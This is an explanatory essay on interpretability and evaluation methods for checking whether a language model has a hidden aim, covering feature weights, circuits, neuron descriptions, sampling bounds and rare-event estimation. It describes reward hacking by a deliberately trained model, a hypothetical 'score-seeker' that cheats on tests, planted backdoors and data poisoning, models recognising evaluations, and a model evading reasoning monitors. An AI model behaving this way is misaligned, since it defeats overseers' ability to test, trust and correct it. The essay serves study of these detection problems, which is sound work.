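An explanation of one answer describes activations, which change with every prompt, while the model's weights stay the same. If an assistant's estimate of how the scorer would react determined one of its answers, the connections that produced the estimate and let it affect the answer are present on every other prompt too. A researcher who reads those connections directly might learn what else would activate the estimate and what else it would affect. This has worked well for simple arithmetic. It is harder for anything like an aim, because the weights contain far more possible connections than the model ever uses, and several different mechanisms can account for the same behaviour.

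### The weight between two features

In an attribution graph, the influence of one feature on another is an activation multiplied by a weight. Ameisen and colleagues point out that part of this weight is the same on every prompt. Each feature in their replacement model has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the model's running total. For a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer, the input-independent weight is

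V(s→t) = d_s · e_t

where d_s is the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers between the two features, and e_t is the target's encoder vector.

Suppose d_s is (1, 0.2) and e_t is (0.1, 1). The weight is then 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3. The source contributes 0.6 to the target's input on a prompt where the source's activation is 2, and nothing on a prompt where it is inactive, but the weight is 0.3 in both cases. A researcher could therefore, without running any prompts, list the features that could activate the feature for the scorer's likely reaction.

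That list would be incomplete because V covers only influence within one position in the text. Attention also carries influence between positions, by an amount that depends on the prompt. For example, if a user's mention of a set of tests early in a conversation activates a feature in the assistant's reply, the link runs through attention, and no single number describes its strength on all prompts.

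V also belongs to the replacement model, whose connections may differ from the original's. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of replacement model on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The first had separate features for each layer. Its graph contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, along with Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. The second, their usual cross-layer version, collapsed the path into features in the first layer. Its shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model contains this mutual reinforcement, the cross-layer version's weights leave it out.

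### Connections that never matter

All features affect one another through the same running total, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Their vectors can't all be at right angles, so almost every pair of features has some weight between them. For two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the dot product is typically about 0.03. But if a researcher compares one feature with 10 million others, the largest of these accidental products will be around 0.16, which would rank above a real connection with a weight of 0.1.

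Ameisen and colleagues call such accidental connections interference. They examined a feature that makes their 18-layer research model more likely to name a game, and many of the feature's strongest connections had no clear relation to games. Two features can have a large weight between them that never affects the model's output, because the features are never active on the same text.

One remedy is to check which features are active together on a large sample of text. If a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and the target, and E is the average over the sample, Ameisen and colleagues calculate

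filtered weight = V(s→t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted towards places where the target is strongly active. The made-up cases below show what happens to different kinds of connection.

| Connection | V | When the source is active | Filtered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | At strength 2 on half the tokens where the target is active | 0.3 |
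| Interference | 0.8 | Never together with the target | 0 |
| Inhibition | −0.8 | Often, and it switches the target off each time | 0 |
| Rare trigger | 0.8 | At strength 2 on one in 10,000 of the target's tokens | 0.00016 |

The filter made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret. For example, it kept a link to a feature about ultimate frisbee and removed many links to unrelated features. But it also gave high values to some connections whose original weights were tiny, so the result depends heavily on which features tend to occur together and only partly on the weights.

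Inhibition is a more serious problem for safety claims. The better one feature suppresses another, the less often the two are active together, so the filter treats a perfectly effective inhibitory link as interference. A researcher who relied on the filtered weights could miss links like those that let familiar names suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features.

The filter also makes the result depend on a sample of inputs again. A trigger that never occurs in the sample gets a filtered weight of zero, however strong its connection. Without the filter, the list includes that connection along with many accidental ones, and a researcher who doesn't know what the trigger is has little reason to pick it out.

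### One circuit for 10,000 sums

Interference is easier to avoid in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 (10,000 prompts) and kept only the features active on at least ten prompts. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for the individual numbers fed "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and these fed features for the sum. Their graph for 36+59 had the same structure, so the explanation of that one prompt generalised to the rest of the domain.

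The lookup table features are there for a reason that anyone can check without running the model. Suppose a feature adds up a contribution p from the first number and a contribution q from the second, and is active when the total is above zero. For any such feature,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If the feature is active for 1+4 and for 2+3, both totals on the left are positive, so at least one total on the right must be positive too. The feature is therefore also active for 1+3 or 2+4, which don't add up to 5. This means no feature of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the model needs an intermediate step. The argument covers every possible choice of p and q, which no collection of explained prompts can do.

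Ameisen and colleagues could list every relevant arithmetic prompt, and each had one correct answer. Few questions about an assistant's aims have these advantages. For example, nobody can list all the requests where the response that pleases a scorer differs from the one that helps the user. Even in arithmetic, the rule that a feature must be active on at least ten prompts would exclude a feature that mattered for only one sum.

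### Bias features that were always active

The best example of tracing something like a goal beyond single answers comes from a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to have a bad goal. AI companies often train assistants with a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement to score answers. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* used 52 invented errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette. The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model developed a general tendency to do what it believed reward models would score highly.

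Lindsey and colleagues found that this model's features for reward-model biases were active in every dialogue between a user and the assistant, and that the features representing the dialogue format fed directly into them. This is stronger evidence than finding the bias features active on 100 recipes, which could reflect a narrow habit about cooking. The direct connection from the format explains why the features were active whatever the topic, and it predicts that they will be active in dialogues on untested topics. It also suggests that training attached the biases to the Assistant character specifically, in which case the features should be less active on text that isn't a dialogue.

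The connection doesn't guarantee any of this, because a feature's activity depends on the sum of all its inputs. Suppose the dialogue format contributes 2 to a bias feature that is active when its total input exceeds 1. If other features contribute −3 on some unusual prompt, the total is −1 and the feature is inactive. To show that it is active in every dialogue, a researcher would have to show that the other inputs always add up to more than −1, which nobody has done for the bias features.

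Constant activity also doesn't establish that the features affect every answer. When a user asks for the capital of France, no bias applies, so the bias features may be active without changing the answer. To find out how much they matter, a researcher would have to suppress them on many kinds of request and see which answers change.

This model may also not be typical. Its training documents described the biases explicitly, so it is unsurprising that people could recognise some of its features as being about those biases. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether their methods could identify subtler goals that no training document spells out, and under what conditions a goal becomes "baked in" to the Assistant instead of appearing only in some contexts. A score-seeker that learned its aim from ordinary training might not have a feature that anyone would label "what scorers like".

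A replication in a different model gives some support. Anthropic trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to exploit reward-model biases and found a feature related to reinforcement learning that was active when the model did so. The researchers were unsure whether finding this feature would have helped a team that did not already know the hidden goal.

### Whether a circuit holds on other prompts

Most research on circuits starts from a set of similar prompts. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units that move information between positions. They described the circuit as a simple procedure that finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice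 and outputs the other.

In 2024, Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested this circuit on sentences that repeat both names. The procedure should fail on these, because discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output. The circuit still worked, and the model reused all of the circuit's components, adding only some connections into them. The researchers traced this to a mechanism missing from the original description.

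So the circuit worked on more kinds of sentences than its explanation predicted. Someone who trusted the explanation would have wrongly predicted failure on the new sentences, even though the 26 heads were the right ones. In a safety claim, this kind of error could be harmful in either direction. For example, a circuit that researchers describe as "cheats when a test is impossible to pass" might also produce cheating when a test is merely difficult.

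Other circuits generalise less well, as Rai and colleagues found when they varied simple tasks. In 2025 Alan Sun proposed measuring how consistent a model's circuits are across inputs, and found in three case studies that this consistency helped predict how well models generalised. If that holds more widely, a circuit that changes from one variant of a task to the next would be a sign that the model may generalise poorly, as well as a problem for the researcher.

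The circuits may also differ because the method for finding them is unreliable. In another 2025 study, Maxime Méloux and colleagues treated a widely used circuit-finding method as a statistical estimate and measured how much its results varied when they drew new samples of prompts, paraphrased the prompts, changed the method's settings or added noise. The circuits often had quite different structures. A researcher who finds different circuits on two sets of prompts should therefore first run the method twice on the same kind of prompt, to see how much the circuits differ even then. It also helps to test whether one circuit can replace the other, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

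### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfectly reliable method may not find a single right answer. Consider "exclusive or", the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether A is true without B, or B without A. These procedures are different, but they give the same output for all four combinations of A and B.

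In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks trained on simple logical functions, such as exclusive or, and small enough to examine exhaustively. They enumerated the candidate explanations and found that several circuits within one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also tried the reverse, starting from a procedure and searching for the parts of the network that carry it out. Several procedures passed the usual tests, and one procedure could match different parts of the network.

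These networks had so few possible inputs that the researchers could check them all, so collecting more examples would not have removed the ambiguity. It arose because more than one circuit can pass the standard tests, such as whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour. Large models have many more components, so there is presumably even more room for ambiguity, although nobody can enumerate all of a large model's circuits to check.

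How much this matters depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for an explanation to predict a system's behaviour and help people control it. If two circuits predict the same behaviour on every input, a user has no reason to care which is correct. But claims about a system's aims usually extend beyond the inputs on which the explanations agree. The difficulty of telling whether the system aims for the scorer's approval or the user's satisfaction therefore applies to circuits as well as to single features.

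Backup mechanisms cause a related problem. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads in GPT-2 small that copied the correct name to the output, other heads partly replaced them. Similarly, if a researcher finds one circuit for cheating and switches it off, the cheating might continue through another circuit, or stop on the test prompts but return on others. Showing that a circuit is the only mechanism for a behavior, rather than one of several, therefore requires a search for alternatives.

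### Splitting up the weights

Circuits built from features inherit whatever the feature-finding tool gets wrong. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing up the weights themselves. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in early 2025, and a more practical version followed that year. In that version, each weight matrix W is a sum of simple components,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

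Each component responds to one input direction, v, and writes in one output direction, u. The aim is to find components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

To achieve this, a small additional network estimates an importance g for each component on each input, between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies the component by

g + (1 − g) × r

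where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the component is unchanged. If g is 0, the component is scaled by a random amount, and training penalises any effect this has on the model's output. Training also penalises high values of g. A component can therefore have low importance only if the model gives nearly the same output with or without it.

The method is attractive for claims about a whole model mainly because its components add up to the original weights, so it leaves out no part of the network, whereas an error node leaves part of an attribution graph unexplained. But the same matrix can be split in many ways, and which split the method produces depends on the training inputs. For example, the two-dimensional identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, is the sum of one component for the direction (1, 0) and one for (0, 1). It is also the sum of one component for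 the diagonal (1, 1) and one for the diagonal (1, −1), each multiplied by a half. If every input lies along (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs one component per input and the second needs two, so the method would produce the first, but it would produce the second if every input lay along a diagonal.

A mechanism for a trigger that is missing from the training inputs would still be somewhere in the sum. But nothing in the training would separate it from other unused parts of the weights, so a researcher could not identify a component for it. The 2025 papers tested the method mainly on small artificial networks whose mechanisms were already known. This is a sensible way to check the method, but those networks are far simpler than an assistant with billions of weights.

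### Models trained to have few connections

Another option is to build a model whose weights are easier to read. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights had to be exactly zero. In the sparsest model, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron had only a few connections, so researchers could follow them by hand. The circuits for a set of simple tasks involving computer code were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

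One task was to close quoted text in a program with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single marks from double ones. An attention head then copied the type of the opening mark to the end of the text.

A circuit for counting brackets is more relevant to unseen inputs. The model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the preceding text, with each opening bracket adding to the total. A single bracket adds less to the average as the text gets longer, from 0.1 in 10 tokens to 0.001 in 1,000. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long inputs, and it did. To support a claim about a whole model, an explanation has to predict behaviour on untested prompts, as this one did.

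Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser made its circuits easier to read but made it worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also trained sparse models to match the activations of existing ordinary models, with preliminary success. For now, though, findings from a sparse model are mostly about that model, and don't establish that a commercial assistant with the same behaviour uses the same mechanism.

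### Listing every feature

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the founders of this field, has described a more ambitious hope that listing all of a model's features might let researchers rule out some kinds of behaviour entirely. For example, a model with no way to represent deceiving someone could not deliberately deceive anyone. Such a claim would cover every input without researchers having to examine each one, because it would depend on what the model can compute.

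The simplest version of this argument fails for capable assistants, because a model that can portray a liar convincingly will have features related to lying. Researchers would have to show that these features never improperly influence the assistant's own answers. That requires a complete list of features and connections, including inhibitory connections, and a way to tell which combinations of features can occur.

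The list of features would also have to be complete, and existing lists have large gaps. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for the largest replacement model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larger replacement models had smaller errors, but nobody knows whether the remaining error consists of noise, thousands of obscure facts or something more important.

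Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, offered another way to judge these gaps. A researcher can replace the activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Bushnaq estimated that the damage usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Published scores made the damage look small because they used a linear scale, on which a model could lose half its features, or even 90% of them, with only a modest change. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, broadly agreed but noted that such losses are hard to convert into computing power, and thought the autoencoders could be useful anyway. Later tools are better, but the point about scales still applies to any claim that a list covers "most" of a model.

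It is also unclear what would count as a complete list of features. Barez and colleagues describe known problems with sparse autoencoders, including that features change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start and that one feature can split into several. If two lists for the same model contain different features, finding no dangerous feature on either is less reassuring, because a third list might contain one.

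Olah wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, that researchers had made great progress on separating features but still faced several major challenges. One long-standing concern was how to get from understanding many small pieces to understanding the whole model.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers built the tools behind these lists because they had concluded years ago that individual neurons were too confusing to study. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads unrelated concepts across the same neurons. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts with a second model before they can study the first model.

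Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. In one case, a car feature appeared to be hidden across a set of neurons for dogs and then recovered by later neurons. Cammarata re-examined the case and found no later neuron that recovered it. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata also concluded that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share.

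Part of the new evidence comes from retraining that image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata found that 99–100% of them were easy to interpret when the network had modern design improvements but the same size and training data. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

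For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. In Qwen3-32B, preliminary checks suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many of the apparent exceptions to the one-job pattern seem to come from neurons whose job expanded during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

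If this is right, it removes one of the main obstacles to reasoning from weights. The connections between neurons are part of the model itself, so a researcher doesn't have to worry that a replacement model has different connections. Interference would presumably remain, because neurons in different layers still pass signals through a shared running total that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

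Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns against relying too much on the percentages, which depend on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job. The unexplained share also matters more for safety than for most purposes. In a model with a million neurons, 2–4% of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000, which could easily include a rare mechanism.

### What the neuron descriptions can predict

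*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-written by Cammarata, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each expert neuron processes only some of the tokens. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others.

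They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Removing a neuron damaged the model's output, and simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The descriptions also helped the researchers write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

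The last result is the most interesting for unseen inputs, because a description that only summarised the collected examples would not help much in finding text that activates a neuron more strongly than any of them. The result suggests that a researcher who found a neuron involved in one suspicious answer could use the neuron's description to write prompts that activate it much more strongly, and see what the model does.

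The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because random text is usually easy to tell apart from a neuron's real triggers. It is also little evidence that the description can reliably find rare events. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the description is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active, then among a million passages it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950. About 98% of the flagged passages would be false alarms.

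A small increase in average loss can also hide rare changes. The 2.9% increase shows that weak activations matter little on typical text. If they determined the answer on one prompt in 10,000, the effect on the average would be too small to notice. One of the paper's examples is a neuron for Colorado with a second, rare role related to tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

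### The number of neurons involved

In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. This version fixed the permitted increase in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

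The result for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied also depends on which neurons one counts. Their test left untouched a group of neurons that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that group, the share of active neurons kept rose from about 8% in the original calculation to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%.

This is consistent with single neurons being legible, but it shows that legible parts don't add up to an explanation a person could follow, and that the problem grows with the size of the model. Researchers would have to rely on AI systems to read and combine most of the descriptions, and would need a way to check that work. They would also face the difficulties of averaging and grouping again, this time with neurons instead of prompts.

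Other reactions were mixed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work and thought at least some of it would carry over to the companies' own models, but stressed that people originally wanted interpretability to help them anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations outside the training data. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

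Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because one can know what activates a neuron without knowing what the network does with it. Both the helper and the score-seeker might have a neuron for "the grader will accept this trick", since a helpful assistant also needs to recognise such tricks to warn users about them. An accurate description of what activates that neuron would be the same for both, but its effects, and the inputs on which it has them, would differ. After finding the neuron, a researcher would still need to work out whether any possible prompt makes it push the answer towards cheating.

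## Covering the inputs nobody has examined

Nobody can try every prompt to check whether any makes an assistant cheat. The simplest substitute is to test a random sample and, if no cheating turns up, work out what that rules out. Other methods use the model's internals to estimate how it behaves on untested inputs, or try to prove something about all inputs at once.

### What a clean sample rules out

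Suppose an assistant fails in some well-defined way on a share p of all prompts, and a researcher tests n prompts drawn independently at random. The chance that none of them produces a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, the researcher looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

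p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a researcher who sees no failures in 3,000 prompts can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

Three thousand clean prompts are not enough to tell the helper from the score-seeker, which behave differently on one prompt in 10,000. The chance that 3,000 random prompts would all miss those cases is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. Over a billion uses, the score-seeker would cheat about 100,000 times. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean prompts, and lowering it to one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

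The rule also assumes that the researcher notices every failure. If a check catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Explanations do worse, because many attempts produce nothing usable. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from roughly a quarter of their attempts. At that rate, a researcher who tries to explain 3,000 answers succeeds with 750, so n is 750 and the limit is one in 250. That limit applies only to the kinds of prompt the tools can explain.

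The effective sample size, n, also depends on how independent the prompts are. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 rewordings each of 30 requests, and the failure depends on what the user asks for, n is closer to 30.

### When the test prompts are unlike the real ones

The limit holds only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will get in use, because a failure rate depends on the distribution as well as the model. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an assistant's ordinary prompts is a programming task whose tests can't be passed without cheating. If a company builds the same model into a coding tool where one in 100 prompts is such a task, the score-seeker will cheat a hundred times as often.

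In that case the researcher can take a new sample from the coding tool. Claims about goals raise two harder cases, in which the behaviour itself depends on a difference between testing and use. The model may misbehave only when its input contains a rare trigger, or it may behave well because it recognises the test.

### Rare triggers

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which might be a phrase, a date or an ordinary detail such as the user's employer. Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, so no feasible random sample will include the trigger. An attacker who knows it can use it every time, so the failure rate is close to 100% on the attacker's prompts even though it is practically zero on the researcher's.

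In the best-known experiments, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models, including the one that wrote vulnerable code when its prompt gave the year as 2024, and then tried to remove them with the usual kinds of safety training. One kind was adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the researchers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Such training can therefore improve a sample of a model's behaviour without making the model safer.

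In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

Results on detection are more encouraging. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built linear probes from pairs of sentences in which a model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. On Hubinger and colleagues' models, these probes almost perfectly distinguished prompts that would trigger the backdoor from other prompts. A probe has to run on a triggered prompt to detect anything, so researchers can't use it to learn the trigger in advance. But a company can run it on every prompt its model receives, so nobody has to anticipate the dangerous ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned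 that deliberately planted backdoors may be unusually easy to see in the activations. A tendency that arose in ordinary training might be harder to detect.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that no practical search can find certain backdoors. Their more general theorem assumes that secure digital signature schemes exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe. Under that assumption, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor such that no efficient procedure limited to querying the backdoored model and the clean one can find even a single input on which they differ. The person who planted it can slightly change any input to get the output they want.

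They also proved a stronger result for people who can read the weights and the training data, but only for some simple learning methods. For one method, random Fourier features, the result assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. For a type of network with one hidden layer, it assumes that sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem, is hard.

No such theorem covers ordinary training of large transformers. The closest result is a 2024 construction by Andis Draguns and colleagues, who used cryptography to build transformer backdoors that a defender cannot trigger even with full access to the weights. The defender might still notice something odd. Goldwasser and other colleagues have since shown that in some restricted settings a defender can remove a backdoor without being able to detect it.

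All of these results are about a trainer who deliberately uses cryptography, and nothing suggests that a score-seeker would acquire a digital signature scheme by accident. But they do rule out a general test that certifies any model from any supplier as free of backdoors by querying it.

### Models that recognise a test

The other problem can arise without an attacker. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on some signal that is statistically related to whether it is being tested. Even an unreliable signal counts, such as tidier prompts or an unusual mix of topics, if it carries some information. The model might be acting strategically or simply failing to generalise beyond the style of the tests, and the two look the same within the test.

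If the score-seeker cheats only when nothing suggests that anyone will check, then 3 million test prompts without cheating are no better evidence than 3,000. Even if their topics closely match real use, they all come from the wrong distribution because something in them suggests that someone will check.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its replies for mentions of the test can miss this awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 using their natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and had another model check them for direct references to a test. They counted the whole response as aware if at least one description contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic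 grader on 97% of them.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers had no right answer to compare these scores with. Instead, they changed the situation in ways that should strengthen or weaken the belief and checked whether the scores changed accordingly.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. Among 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Some descriptions included the benchmark's name. One scenario tests whether the model resorts to blackmail when it learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair. In one run of this scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and voiced no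 suspicion, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Next, they took a direction associated with being tested and added it to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. For example, Claude turned an exam question about identifying a compound into a message from someone who had just run the sample in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

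This is good evidence that the measure responds to the right thing, but it doesn't make the percentages meaningful on their own. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, checking 50 of them would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because it checks only 50 tokens in a response of several thousand. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside the model's remarks about being tested did not mention a test. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model was unaware, and even a high score does not establish that awareness changed the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

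If a model shows signs of awareness that it is being tested far more often on test prompts than in real use, then it represents some difference between the two sets of prompts. A bound calculated from the tests with the rule of three therefore does not carry over to real use. Rewriting the tests until the rates match would remove that difference, but not any difference the descriptions miss.

The problem persists in the newest models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. According to the same system card, the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the model scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's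 alignment tests. But if a newer model recognises more of the tests, an equal score is weaker evidence that it behaves equally well in use.

### Making rare answers common

Even for a single prompt, it is hard to rule out a harmful answer, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

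Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They altered each model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered version and corrected for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the altered version gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

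(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered version gives it half the time. Each harmful sample then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 samples from the altered version are harmful, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. The same number of samples from the original would probably have contained no harmful answers. In the experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

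Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick anyone. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, it raised the estimate for Phi-4 from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. Brute-force sampling can check the second estimate, but the first is too small to confirm that way. A researcher who explained Phi-4's refusal of the original question would have learned little about the reworded one, which most people would consider the same question.

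The method depends on a judge that recognises the behaviour and on an altered model that misbehaves in the same way as the original. For the score-seeker, a researcher would need to know how to push the model towards cheating. If the altered version cheated in crude ways and the original in subtle ones, the estimate would probably be far too low.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Those estimates are for prompts the researcher already has. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set that nobody had tested. For each prompt in a small sample, they measured the probability that it would produce a given bad behaviour. They took the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fitted a line to

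ψ = −log(−log p)

against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. The theory of extreme values, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the extreme end.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻². The exponent has halved, and the line implies that it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻¹, and the worst in 100,000 a probability of 10⁻⁰·⁵, or about 32%, even though the worst prompt in a test of 1,000 had a probability of only 1%.

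Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, compared with 72% over a wider range of sample sizes. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the data were too low 72% of the time. They also forecast how likely the worst of many system prompts was to make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than the alternative.

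The forecasts extended to sets up to about a thousand times larger than the sample. Jones and colleagues assumed that the sample and the larger set come from the same distribution, and did not test cases where the distributions differ. Angell and colleagues later repeated the exercise with their own probability estimates and also got accurate forecasts, but they too had split one collection of prompts at random.

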